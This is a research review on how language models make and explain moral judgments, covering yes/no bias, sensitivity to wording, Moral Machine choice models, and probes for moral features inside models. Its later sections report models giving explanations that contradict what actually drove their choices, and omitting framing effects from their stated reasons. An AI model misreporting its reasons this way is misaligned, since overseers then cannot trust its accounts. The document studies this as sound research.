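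Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people. Dolan (2025) describes the studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first study, the models and 285 Americans considered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems, and the models favored inaction in the dilemmas more strongly than people did. In the second, with 474 new participants, the researchers reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. People's answers stayed fairly stable, while the models tended to answer "no" regardless of which choice that meant. Cheung and colleagues note in a preprint that GPT-4o was an exception. A third study found both biases in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

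The models favored inaction even when acting wouldn't break any moral rule. Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, which can justify favoring inaction in some cases, but not in these. Answering "no" to both versions of a question is much harder to defend than favoring inaction.

A "no" could reflect a preference for the word itself, for the place where it appears on the page, or for rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these in 1.35 million trials with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Each of the 20 dilemmas offers one act that breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Let p₁ be the probability that a model endorses this act when "yes" means endorsing it, and p₂ the probability when "no" does. Then:

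**stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1**

**bias = p₁ − p₂**

If p₁ is 0.3 and p₂ is 0.9, the model's stance is +0.2, slightly in favor of the act, and its bias is −0.6, a strong pull toward "no". Huang then varied the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The table shows three models with reasoning switched off, so they answer without first working through the problem in writing. Each figure can range from −1 to +1.

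| Model | Total yes–no bias | Pull toward "yes" | Pull toward the first option | Pull toward agreeing, with neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models were biased toward the word "no" and toward whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna would pass a test that only compared "do you approve?" with "do you oppose?", but when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", it tended to agree with either question. Presumably a bias against the word "yes" hides this tendency when the labels are "yes" and "no".

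Huang also had the models rate each act on a numerical scale, in 24 formats. Those ratings were much steadier than the yes-or-no answers, and decisions the models stated in their own words mostly matched them. So the models seem to have had a fairly stable assessment of each dilemma, and much of the inconsistency arose when they had to convert it into a one-word verdict. But these dilemmas were well known, and the ratings might be less steady on unfamiliar ones.

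Wording affects a model's verdict more when the case is close. Huang models the probability of endorsing an act as σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ turns any number into a probability. Here θ is the model's stance, m is how far the wording shifts it up or down, and a smaller s means a sharper switch from one verdict to the other. If m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, a model with no preference (θ = 0) endorses the act 82% of the time under one wording and 18% under the other. A model with θ = 0.9 endorses it 99.8% and 95% of the time. A test made up of easy cases would therefore miss most of the effect of wording.

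A model's answer to a moral question can change when only the format changes. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers shifted when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral preferences don't hold up.

### When should a verdict change?

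A system whose verdicts never changed would be no better. Adding "in India" should have changed Delphi's answer about eating with your left hand, but it didn't. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues define moral competence as producing morally appropriate outputs based on morally relevant considerations. They contrast it with moral performance, which requires only the appropriate outputs. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes their worry as a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it.

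Standard dilemmas can't rule this out, because they and the commentary on them are probably in the models' training data. Haas and colleagues want unfamiliar questions in which testers can change many details, some relevant and some not. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, gives an example. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it's usually fine if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's verdicts should follow the same pattern. The *Nature* paper proposes such tests but doesn't report results, so it doesn't establish how often current models would fail them.

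van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, made changes of this sort to 2,939 quarrels from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, which had to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same text again) | 8.3% |
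| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| A cue that might affect blame, such as "everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The point of view and the forum's vocabulary | 24.3% |
| The instructions, moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| The order, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |

Trivial edits changed no more verdicts than rerunning the same text did, so they seem harmless. Moving the instructions adds nothing to the story, so any verdict changes it causes beyond that baseline are errors, or at least signs that the model's verdicts are unstable.

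The point of view is a less clear case. A first-person account gives only one side of a quarrel, so a sensible judge might trust it less than a neutral report of the same events. The cues about blame are even more mixed. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence of a pattern, which could rightly count against the narrator.

One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. When his story ended by asking whether he was wrong, three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced the question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. His confidence afterward doesn't change what he did, but it might be weak evidence of how he spoke to her. A human reader might also like him less for it. The verdicts alone don't show whether the models used the sentence as evidence or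 as a cue to disapprove.

Shaw and colleagues had a similar problem when choosing texts meant to be irrelevant. They left out stories about a death in the family, because grief might excuse someone from ordinary duties, and they concede that irrelevance is subjective and depends on context. If holism about reasons is right, no list of irrelevant details will hold for every case, so testers have to decide relevance case by case, much as GenEth's ethicist does when she names a new feature.

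### Do newer models fail less?

The six models that Kilov and colleagues tested are now old. Lazar, who worked on that study, thinks that current systems are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human", and recommends trying the best models with reasoning switched on. He bases this view partly on the quality of their answers to almost any moral problem. Those answers are some reason to think that current systems notice more relevant features than earlier models did. But a good answer to one version of a question doesn't show that the model would give the same answer to another version.

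Shaw and colleagues' results partly support his optimism. The mood of a text had little effect on GPT-4.1's judgments of other people, though unpleasant texts still made it less likely to choose the better act in easy dilemmas. Larger models in the same family weren't consistently less affected by irrelevant context. Telling models to ignore that context didn't reliably reduce its effect, and for two of them it made the effect larger.

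In the most recent evidence, Huang tested models up to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna and found no steady improvement from one generation to the next. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one bias. Opus 5 had only small biases at maximum reasoning, but several with reasoning off. Reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's total bias 0.70 closer to zero and roughly halved Luna's tendency to agree, from 0.42 to 0.22. In Sonnet 4.6, it removed the effect of the options' order but not the preference for a particular word.

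van Nuenen and Sachdeva found less benefit. They tested o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude with extended reasoning, all of which work through a problem before answering. These models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers altered the instructions or the required order of the answer. The written reasoning included more rechecking on the cases where verdicts were least stable, which suggests that the models were responding to hard cases without settling them.

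Cheung and colleagues' fourth study, which compared three versions of Llama 3.1, suggests why more capable models might keep these biases. The version trained as a chatbot strongly favored inaction and answering "no", while the pretrained version and one trained on data from psychology experiments did not. At least in this model, the biases came from the training meant to make it a better assistant.

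### Cases that should get no verdict

A hand-specified system seems to have an advantage on unfamiliar cases, because a person can check whether its list of moral features covers the case. The system doesn't check this itself, though, so MedEthEx gives no warning that its advice on the patient with tuberculosis ignores the danger to others.

Learned systems usually give a verdict, especially when someone asks them to decide. Delphi cannot decline, since even "discretionary" is a verdict. Chat models can, but how often they do depends heavily on the prompt. On the Reddit quarrels, the four models withheld a verdict only 0.2% of the time when they had to explain first and 2.0% when the instructions were in a system message, although they could ask for more information. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva supplied the quarrel with no instructions, 21% of the responses gave no verdict. Huang presented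 two courses of action and asked for a decision in the model's own words, and 97.5% of the responses chose one.

Their uncertainty can still show up if someone asks repeatedly. van Nuenen and Sachdeva put the same quarrel to a model 15 times and measured how widely its verdicts spread:

**spread = −(Σ pₖ log pₖ) / log 5**

Here pₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict k, out of five possible verdicts. The result is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the five verdicts are equally common. When the result was 0.05, an edit to the story had a 15% to 25% chance of changing the verdict, depending on the model. When it was 0.4, roughly a 65–35 split between two verdicts, the chance was 35% to 55%.

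Inconsistent answers to a repeated question are a useful warning sign, but they mostly reveal close calls. A model that has missed a relevant feature may give the same wrong answer every time. GPT-4.1 gave identical verdicts in three runs on 96.1% of the quarrels, yet moving its instructions to a system message changed 39% of its verdicts in a smaller sample.

Models do better when someone asks directly what information is missing. On the published dilemmas, Kilov and colleagues' judges preferred suggestions from four of the six models to those from members of the public, although only Gemini 1.5 Flash kept that advantage on the cluttered stories. A health-care worker could ask a chat model what else matters about the patient with tuberculosis, and it might well mention infection. With MedEthEx, she would have to read the three duties and notice that none of them covers infection.

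## What can choices alone reveal about the features behind them?

Rewording a dilemma can show that a detail affects a model's verdict, but not how much each moral feature counts. To measure that, researchers collect many choices, list the features that might matter, and find the weights that best predict the choices. They don't need to know how a person or model made the choices, so the method works for both.

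### From weights to probabilities

A choice model gives each option a value and turns the values into a probability. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, applied one to the Moral Machine, an online game about a driverless car that must kill one of two groups. The player decides which group to save. In a simple version of the model, the value of saving a group is the sum of its members' weights:

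**value = Σ uᵢ nᵢ**

Here uᵢ is the weight of one type of character, such as a girl or a dog, and nᵢ is how many of them are in the group. If L and R are the values of the left and right groups, the softmax formula gives the probability that a player saves the left one:

**P(left) = e^L / (e^L + e^R)**

Suppose a girl on the left has a weight of 1.3 and an old woman on the right has a weight of 0.4. The probability of saving the girl is 3.67 / (3.67 + 1.49), or 71%. The model can also include principles, which add to or subtract from a side's value when they apply. If the car must swerve to save the girl and swerving counts −0.3, her side's value falls to 1.0 and the probability to 65%. If she is also crossing illegally and that counts −1.0, the value falls to 0 and the probability to 40%.

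Logistic regression, a standard fitting procedure, starts from the recorded choices and finds the feature weights that make them most probable. Delphi's training had the same objective, but the numbers it adjusted were not tied to named features.

Only the difference between the two values affects the prediction, so adding a man to both groups doesn't change it. The size of the weights also depends on how consistently people choose. Doubling every weight in the first example would raise the girl's chance from 71% to 86%, so larger weights may mean that players care more about age or just that they answer more consistently.

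In *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, a review of 277 studies, Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) warn that additive choice models can mislead about moral choices, because people often rely on emotions, rules of thumb or duties instead of adding up benefits. Including duties as terms in the sum only partly solves this problem, because a large enough benefit can still outweigh any duty, as in Hooker and Kim's shareholder example.

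### Fitting the Moral Machine

The game collected 39.61 million choices from 2.3 million people in 233 countries, according to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026). Agrawal and colleagues used the 15.2 million decisions in which the car was empty and both groups were pedestrians. Their main choice model had 22 weights: one for each of 20 characters, one for swerving, and one for crossing illegally.

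They compared it with a neural network that had 42 inputs: the 20 characters on the left, the 20 on the right, the car's side and the crossing signal. The network had more than 3,000 adjustable numbers and could combine its inputs in any way that helped. The table shows how often each model predicted players' choices in dilemmas outside its training data.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
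| The 20 characters only | 71.9% |
| Both (22 weights) | 75.6% |
| Adding six differences between the groups | 76.0% |
| Adding finer differences, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% |
| Adding pairs of conditions | 76.4% |
| Adding sets of three conditions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

Players often disagreed about the same dilemma, so no model could get close to 100%. Always predicting the majority's choice in each dilemma would be right 80.4% of the time, and even that figure is inflated because the majorities are calculated from the same choices being predicted.

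The network outperformed the 22 weights by only 1.2 points, but across millions of decisions that gap meant players were responding to something the choice model couldn't represent. The network didn't show what that was, so the researchers had to find it themselves, and they developed a way to decide where to look.

### Why compare one model with another?

A large gap between the choice model's prediction and the data can come from bad data, which limits the obvious approach of studying the dilemmas with the largest gaps. In the dilemma with the largest gap, the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 players let the humans die, while the choice model predicted 11.5%. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11.3% to 25.5% of players did this, so the model was probably right and the data wrong. Agrawal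 and colleagues call this noise, but chance alone could hardly shift 649 answers so far, and a recording fault seems more likely.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the choice model with the network instead of the data. They call this Scientific Regret Minimization, because it counts only the errors that a better model could have avoided. Let y be the recorded share of players who made a choice, f the share without noise, and g the choice model's prediction. If the noise has variance σ², then on average:

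**(y − g)² = (f − g)² + σ²**

The choice model's real error is f − g, and the noise hides it. Replacing the data with the network's prediction, f̂, gives:

**(f̂ − g)² = (f − g)² + 2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²**

The network is a better guide than the data when the last two terms together average less than σ². For example, if noise typically moves the recorded share by 10 percentage points, σ² is 0.01, and if the network is typically off by 3 points, the last term is 0.0009. If the two models' errors are also unrelated, the middle term averages zero, and the network adds less than a tenth as much distortion as the data. More training data reduces the network's errors but not the noise in each dilemma, so the method needs a very large dataset.

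It also misses any mistake that the network shares with the choice model, because their predictions agree. Nobody can observe f, so the researchers couldn't check the condition directly. They assumed it held once the network predicted choices better than the choice model did.

### Naming what the network had found

The largest gaps between the two models fell into recognizable groups. Agrawal and colleagues list some in an earlier paper, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019). In one dilemma, a car heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally can swerve into a cat crossing legally. Players saved the woman 77.9% of the time. The network predicted 79.7%, but the choice model predicted only 41.1%, because its penalties for swerving and crossing illegally outweighed the difference in value it assigned to the woman and the cat. The researchers added a feature for dilemmas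 with only humans on one side and only animals on the other.

Another group of errors involved age. In one dilemma, the car was heading for a boy crossing illegally, while an old man crossed legally on the other side. Players saved the old man 35% of the time, but the choice model predicted 64.7%. The researchers added five features: old against young, male against female, fat against fit, high against low status, and more people against fewer. In later rounds, they separated out pregnant women, doctors and criminals, and combined these features with the signal and the car's position.

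With 211 weights, the final model is readable mainly in the sense that each weight has a name. Building it still required human judgment. When the researchers instead gave a statistical procedure 1,562 features, including combinations of two or three inputs, and let it discard the useless ones, it reached only 75.9%. The feature "only humans on one side and only animals on the other" depends on all the characters at once, so no combination of three inputs can express it.

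### Three effects and their tests

The method suggested three patterns in people's judgments. Agrawal and colleagues tested these patterns in preregistered experiments, for which they recruited 2,086 people online.

The first experiment tested whether people deny criminals the protection they give other humans. Participants chose whether to save a dog or a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than the others, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. When the car was heading for a person crossing legally, 65% saved the criminal and 89% saved the ordinary man.

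The second effect concerns children who cross illegally. In the original data, when the car was heading for a girl crossing illegally, with an old woman on the other side, players saved the girl 66% of the time. With a woman added to both groups, they saved the girl's group 53% of the time. A simple weighted sum predicts no change. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that players excuse children for not knowing better but blame an adult who crosses with them. Three of the four differences they predicted in the new experiment were significant. However, the published table, as labelled, shows people saving the child's group more often when an adult was present, which contradicts the text and the original data. The column labels may be swapped, but the discrepancy makes this effect less secure than the others.

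The third experiment used dilemmas with no crossing signal, so nobody could tell who was at fault. When the car was heading for a woman with a man on the other side, 55% of participants saved her, close to the 50% midpoint between the rates for legal and illegal crossing. When it was heading for the man, only 14% saved him, well below the 25% midpoint. People seemed to give the woman the benefit of the doubt and treat the man almost as if he had crossed illegally. The same pattern appeared with athletes and large people, and all eight of the researchers' predictions held.

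These are real discoveries, but the method can find only missing combinations of features that the game's designers had coded, not missing features. Like Guarini's network, this one couldn't respond to anything outside its coding, such as whether a pedestrian was a parent. Even the six differences between groups were ones that the designers had deliberately varied without telling the players.

### The same test for language models

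Kazuhiro Takemoto adapted the Moral Machine for language models in 2024, and a 2025 study with Ahmad extended the test to 52 models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) covers 75 model configurations. Each judged 10,000 scenarios, or 5,000 if it reasoned at length before answering. The scenarios varied in nine factors: age, gender, social status, fitness, species, legality, the number of characters, whether the car swerves, and whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians.

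Takemoto measured each factor by its average marginal component effect, which is how much the probability of a choice changes when only that factor changes, averaged over the scenarios. For people worldwide, the effect of being young is 0.49, so players spared the young 49 percentage points more often than the old. This measure is easier to interpret than a softmax weight but depends more on the mix of scenarios. A weight of 0.9 raises a 50% chance to 71% but a 95% chance only to 98%, so a factor will look weaker if the test includes many one-sided dilemmas.

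Nine effects for a model and nine for people give a distance between them:

**D = √Σ(mₖ − hₖ)²**

Here mₖ is the model's effect for factor k and hₖ is the human effect. Larger models tended to be closer to people, with D roughly proportional to size^(−0.10), so D would be about 21% smaller for a model ten times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation on a logarithmic scale. Models with extended reasoning were also closer, especially the smaller ones. Release date made no difference once Takemoto had accounted for size, though 95% of the models came out within two years of each other.

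The distance doesn't show which factors a model weighs differently from people. A model that gives too much weight to gender can be exactly as far from people as one that gives too little weight to the number of lives. A small distance doesn't mean better morals either, since players also favored athletes over large people, and a model has to share that preference to score well.

Systems with similar preferences on each factor can also combine the factors differently. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney, with three attributes for each patient. Often one attribute almost entirely decided the choice, whatever the other two were, which is closer to ranking the attributes strictly than to weighing them. A weighted sum can produce the same choices as a strict ranking if the top attribute has a large enough weight. But when the choices are perfectly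 consistent, logistic regression never converges on a weight, because larger weights always fit slightly better. A reported weight of 20 might then reflect only when the software stopped.

### A small network trained on the game

A choice model may predict a network's choices well without working the way the network does. With a very small network, researchers can check both the predictions and the workings. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on Moral Machine decisions. It has two layers and about 104,000 adjustable numbers, and it predicted 77.1% of choices in new scenarios. Instead of text, it takes coded entries for the characters in a scenario. Each entry records who is affected, how many there are and which group they belong to.

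Goel and colleagues measured each character's contribution by generating 20,000 scenarios and comparing the network's output with and without that character, adjusting for group size. A pregnant woman raised the probability of saving a group by 0.12 and a girl by 0.09, while a criminal lowered it by 0.10. Ordinary men and women made almost no difference.

The network's choices between pairs yielded a weight for each character, and the weighted sums were then used to label real scenarios. The network agreed with these labels 92.1% of the time, whereas always giving the more common label would score 77.7%. The network therefore behaves largely, but not entirely, like a weighted sum.

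The activity of 45 of the 256 neurons in one part of the network's second layer could be used to predict these labels about 95% of the time. Removing those neurons lowered agreement by only 1.2 points, so most of the calculation of the sum either happens elsewhere or has a backup. Attention patterns related to criminal status reportedly appear mainly in the first layer and those related to species in the second, but this evidence is correlational and doesn't establish that either layer causes the preference.

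### What no amount of data can settle

Choices can reveal the separate weights of two features only if the features don't always occur together. Suppose that in every dilemma the larger group is also the only one with a child, and players save that group 88% of the time. In the softmax formula, 88% corresponds to a difference in value of 2. The weights of youth and numbers must therefore add up to 2, but the data can't determine how much each contributes.

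| Weight of youth | Weight of numbers | Fits the data? | Predicted chance of saving one child over two adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Yes | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | Yes | 12% |

If the younger group in every dilemma is also the larger one, choices can't reveal whether youth or number decided them. More dilemmas of the same kind wouldn't help, but a few with one child against two adults would settle it. The Moral Machine mostly avoids this problem because it varies characters at random. Hospital records and quarrels on Reddit aren't randomized, so features such as youth and innocence tend to occur together in them.

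The longer the list of features, the harder it is to tell from choices alone which ones mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. We assume that the student wanted small classes, not a college that comes earlier in the alphabet, but a statistical model has no basis for favoring either explanation. When the options are texts, a network turns each one into thousands of numbers, so almost any choice has many possible explanations.

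One solution is to have a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option, condense the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as privacy, and fit weights to those alone. In an experiment on moral dilemmas with 450 people, these dimensions predicted new choices better than random ones did, and letting people correct the inferred preferences improved the predictions further. The method assumes that people choose for the kinds of reasons a language model would suggest. This is usually a sensible assumption for people, but it would be a poor one for a model whose choices depend on the word "no" or the order of the options.

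When a relevant feature is left off the list, the weights of related features absorb its influence. In the model of Moral Machine choices that Agrawal and colleagues built by statistical selection, which had no feature for humans against animals, a man has a weight of 0.69 and a dog 0.15. Their final model adds that feature, with a weight of 1.03, and a man then has 0.34 and a dog 0.33. Players still valued men more than dogs, but the new feature now accounts for the difference, so a character's weight means little without the rest of the list.

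A language model's choices may depend on a feature that nobody thought to vary. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) describes earlier tests of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models in which gender and age affected trolley-style decisions but nationality mattered most. Nationality isn't one of the nine Moral Machine factors, so a study limited to those nine would have missed its effect, or attributed it to social status if the two had varied together.

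Whether choices can separate two features matters when researchers apply the fitted weights to new cases. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits 24 weights to the Moral Machine choices of each of 137 countries, then uses them to predict how the countries would vote on 10,000 random dilemmas in which all 24 features vary independently. If the original choices couldn't separate two of the features, the predicted votes depend partly on an arbitrary division of weight between them.

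### Do models' stated reasons match their choices?

A model can also be asked why it chose an option, but its explanation may not reflect what influenced the choice. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which show up in their choices, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. A common test of a model's explanations changes one detail in a prompt. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions the detail when the change altered the decision and omits the detail when the decision stayed the same.

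*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Moral Machine. If the car continues straight, four men die, and if it swerves, four women die. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. In the original dilemma, continuing straight spared the women, so that choice fit both a principle of inaction and a preference for women. In the swapped version, continuing straight would have killed the women, so the choice to swerve fit only the preference and contradicted the stated principle.

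To measure how often this happens, Mayne and colleagues had other models predict what a model would do in a slightly different case, with and without its explanation of the original choice. They report the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

**gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)**

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the accuracy of predictions about its answers from 72.5% to 82.05%, eliminating about 35% of the errors. Each of the 18 models' explanations helped on average across seven datasets, which also covered subjects such as heart disease and income. A model's own explanations helped slightly more than those from other models that had given the same answer, so models seem to have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

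The Moral Machine had the lowest gain of the seven datasets, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B the gain was −30.4%, so an observer would have predicted its choices better by ignoring its reasons. Mayne and colleagues warn that the datasets differ in difficulty and in other ways, so the moral subject matter may not explain the low figure. Still, this is the most direct evidence on moral choices, and it gives little reason to trust a model's account of them.

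*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared models' stated reasons with fitted weights, though not on moral dilemmas. Models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers fitted a weight to each attribute and multiplied it by the difference between the two options' ratings. If safety has a weight of 0.8 and one drug is two levels safer, safety contributes 1.6 in its favor. Freedman and Toni treated the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice as the one that drove it.

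The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute a model named matched the fitted one only 61.0% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the method. When the prediction was wrong, the model was usually giving a reason for the option the weights had not predicted, so its reason was unlikely to match. Leaving those cases out could raise the match rate to as much as 76%. But the chosen option was never better on more than three attributes, so even a guess would often match. The models did avoid absurd reasons. When one attribute was the thickness of a label's border, they named it in about 0.2% of answers.

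Models' explanations are much less likely to mention some influences than others. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 decided whether to go ahead with a deployment. Changing how a report framed the evidence reversed between half and four-fifths of a selected set of decisions, but only 20% to 68% of explanations mentioned the framing. The paper notes that a changed number is easier to name than a changed tone, so a model may leave out the framing without hiding anything.

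In all these comparisons, the researchers don't know the true reason either. Freedman and Toni describe their fitted weights as a reconstruction, and a mismatch could mean that the model misreported its reason or that the weights are wrong. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) avoids this by using invented characters, each with five preference weights that the researchers set in advance. It asks for decisions and self-reported weights in separate conversations, so the model can't work out its report from an earlier answer. Nobody set an ordinary chat model's preference weights in advance, so checking its stated reasons against the features it uses requires looking at its hidden states.

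## Can moral features be found inside a large language model?

Researchers first searched language models for a single scale from wrong to right. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early Google model. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?", and BERT turned each question into a list of numbers. They then used a standard statistical method to find the line along which these lists differed most, and called it the moral direction. A phrase's moral score was its position on that line, rescaled so that "killing people" scores −1. The scores correlated strongly with yes-or-no answers from 29 students (r = 0.78) and 234 people online (r = 0.79). They also reflected some context, since "killing" scored −0.9 and "killing time" +0.4. But "eating meat" scored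 −0.6, the same as "stealing", while the online participants' answers put it at +0.8. The correlation also depended on the verbs, which the researchers had picked using an earlier study's ranking of good and bad actions. With random verbs, it was moderate at best.

A single score can't show why an act is wrong. If theft and cruelty both score −0.7, the number doesn't distinguish a violation of property from an injury. To find separate moral features, researchers need several directions and a way to compare them.

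### Probes, directions and cosines

To build a linear probe that reads harm from hidden states, a researcher could start with minimal pairs, which are texts that differ in a few words and in one property of interest, such as "the guard hit the prisoner" and "the guard greeted the prisoner". The model processes each text, and the probe learns one weight for each number in the hidden state:

**P(harm) = σ(w · h + b)**

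Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, w · h is the weighted sum of the numbers in h, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 3 and 1, with weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of −1, the total would be 1 and the probability of harm would be 73%. This is the same logistic regression that researchers fit to moral choices, except that the inputs are thousands of unnamed numbers.

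The weights also define a direction in the space of hidden states. Moving a hidden state along it raises the probe's estimate of harm. A simpler way to get a direction needs no probe:

**v = (average h for texts with harm) − (average h for texts without harm)**

The cosine measures how similar two directions are:

**cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)**

The cosine of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the directions for harm and betrayal had a cosine of 1, they would separate both kinds of wrong from neutral texts but not from each other. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0, so even a modest positive value can be informative.

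### Six probes and what they share

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each category in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. The study covers three base models (models that have had only pretraining) from the research institute Ai2: a small and a larger version of OLMo-2, and OLMoE, which uses only some of its sub-networks for each piece of text.

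Each foundation had 40 minimal pairs, 32 for training and 8 for testing. Every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, but a probe with a true accuracy of about 79% could also get a perfect score on 16 test sentences. In the small OLMo-2, every probe scored about 94% or more in the first layer. That layer has done little to combine the words, so individual words may be enough to tell apart the two sentences in many of the pairs.

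The cosines between the six moral directions are more informative than the probes' accuracy. Values near 1 would mean that the model had one general pattern for moral content, and values near 0 would mean six unrelated patterns. In a middle layer of the small model, the average was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, and their average cosine was 0.013. The moral directions therefore share something that the non-moral ones do not.

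The similarity between the moral probes may come from emotion rather than morality, since moral sentences also tend to be emotional. The paper acknowledges that it didn't test this explanation. The comparison was also fairly weak, because care and loyalty are related subjects, while there is little reason to expect tense and topic to have much in common. Comparing the moral probes with probes for six emotions would be a harder test.

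The paper also reports that the six directions span five "effective dimensions", meaning that it takes five independent axes to capture at least 90% of the variation among them. Five is the most the method can give for six directions, and six random directions would also give five, so the result rules out only a single moral pattern and is not evidence of rich structure.

### A test that could not succeed

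Moral Foundations Theory also divides the foundations into those that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and those that bind groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). If a model's directions followed this division, directions from the same category would be more alike than directions from different categories. In the same middle layer, the average cosine similarity was 0.265 within categories and 0.260 between them.

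To find out whether chance could produce such a gap, Reblitz-Richardson compared the theory's division with the nine other ways to split six foundations into two groups of three. With only ten splits in total, the p-value would have been 0.10 even if the theory's split had shown the largest gap, so no result could have been statistically significant at the usual cutoff of 0.05. With eight foundations in two groups of four, there would be 35 splits and the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.03.

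Nothing could have passed this test, so failing it is not evidence against the theory. But the tiny gap and the theory's split never ranking above fourth in any layer of the small model are some evidence against a strong grouping.

The small number of examples limits how finely the directions can be compared. Each probe in the small model has 2,049 adjustable parameters and only 64 training sentences, so many different sets of weights can separate the sentences perfectly. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on random resamples of the pairs, the new directions typically had a cosine of about 0.8 with the originals. This is enough stability to show that the six directions differ, but not enough to interpret a gap of 0.005.

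### Directions for dilemmas

The same paper asks what happens when two foundations conflict. In one of its dilemmas, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more pain, which sets care against authority. There are 15 possible pairs of foundations, and each got its own probe. The question is how much of a dilemma's direction, d, lies in the plane formed by the directions for its two foundations:

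**S = |projection of d onto the plane|²**

With d scaled to length 1, S is 1 if the two foundations account for the whole direction. In each dilemma's best layer, S averaged 0.118, compared with 0.044 for foundations that weren't part of the dilemma and about 0.001 for random vectors. The direction for a dilemma about care and authority therefore contains some of each, but the two foundations don't account for about 88% of it. Using all six foundations instead of two raised the average across layers only from 0.091 to 0.109.

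Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the rest represents the conflict itself, before the model settles on an answer. The paper also says the rest may reflect a difference in style, since the dilemmas read like little stories and the single-foundation examples like plain statements. Sampling error probably contributes too. Each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs, and random error in a direction mostly falls outside any given plane, which lowers S. The result is decent evidence that the models represent the foundations in a dilemma, but it doesn't show what else they represent or how they weigh one foundation against the other.

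### Foundation vectors in 14 models

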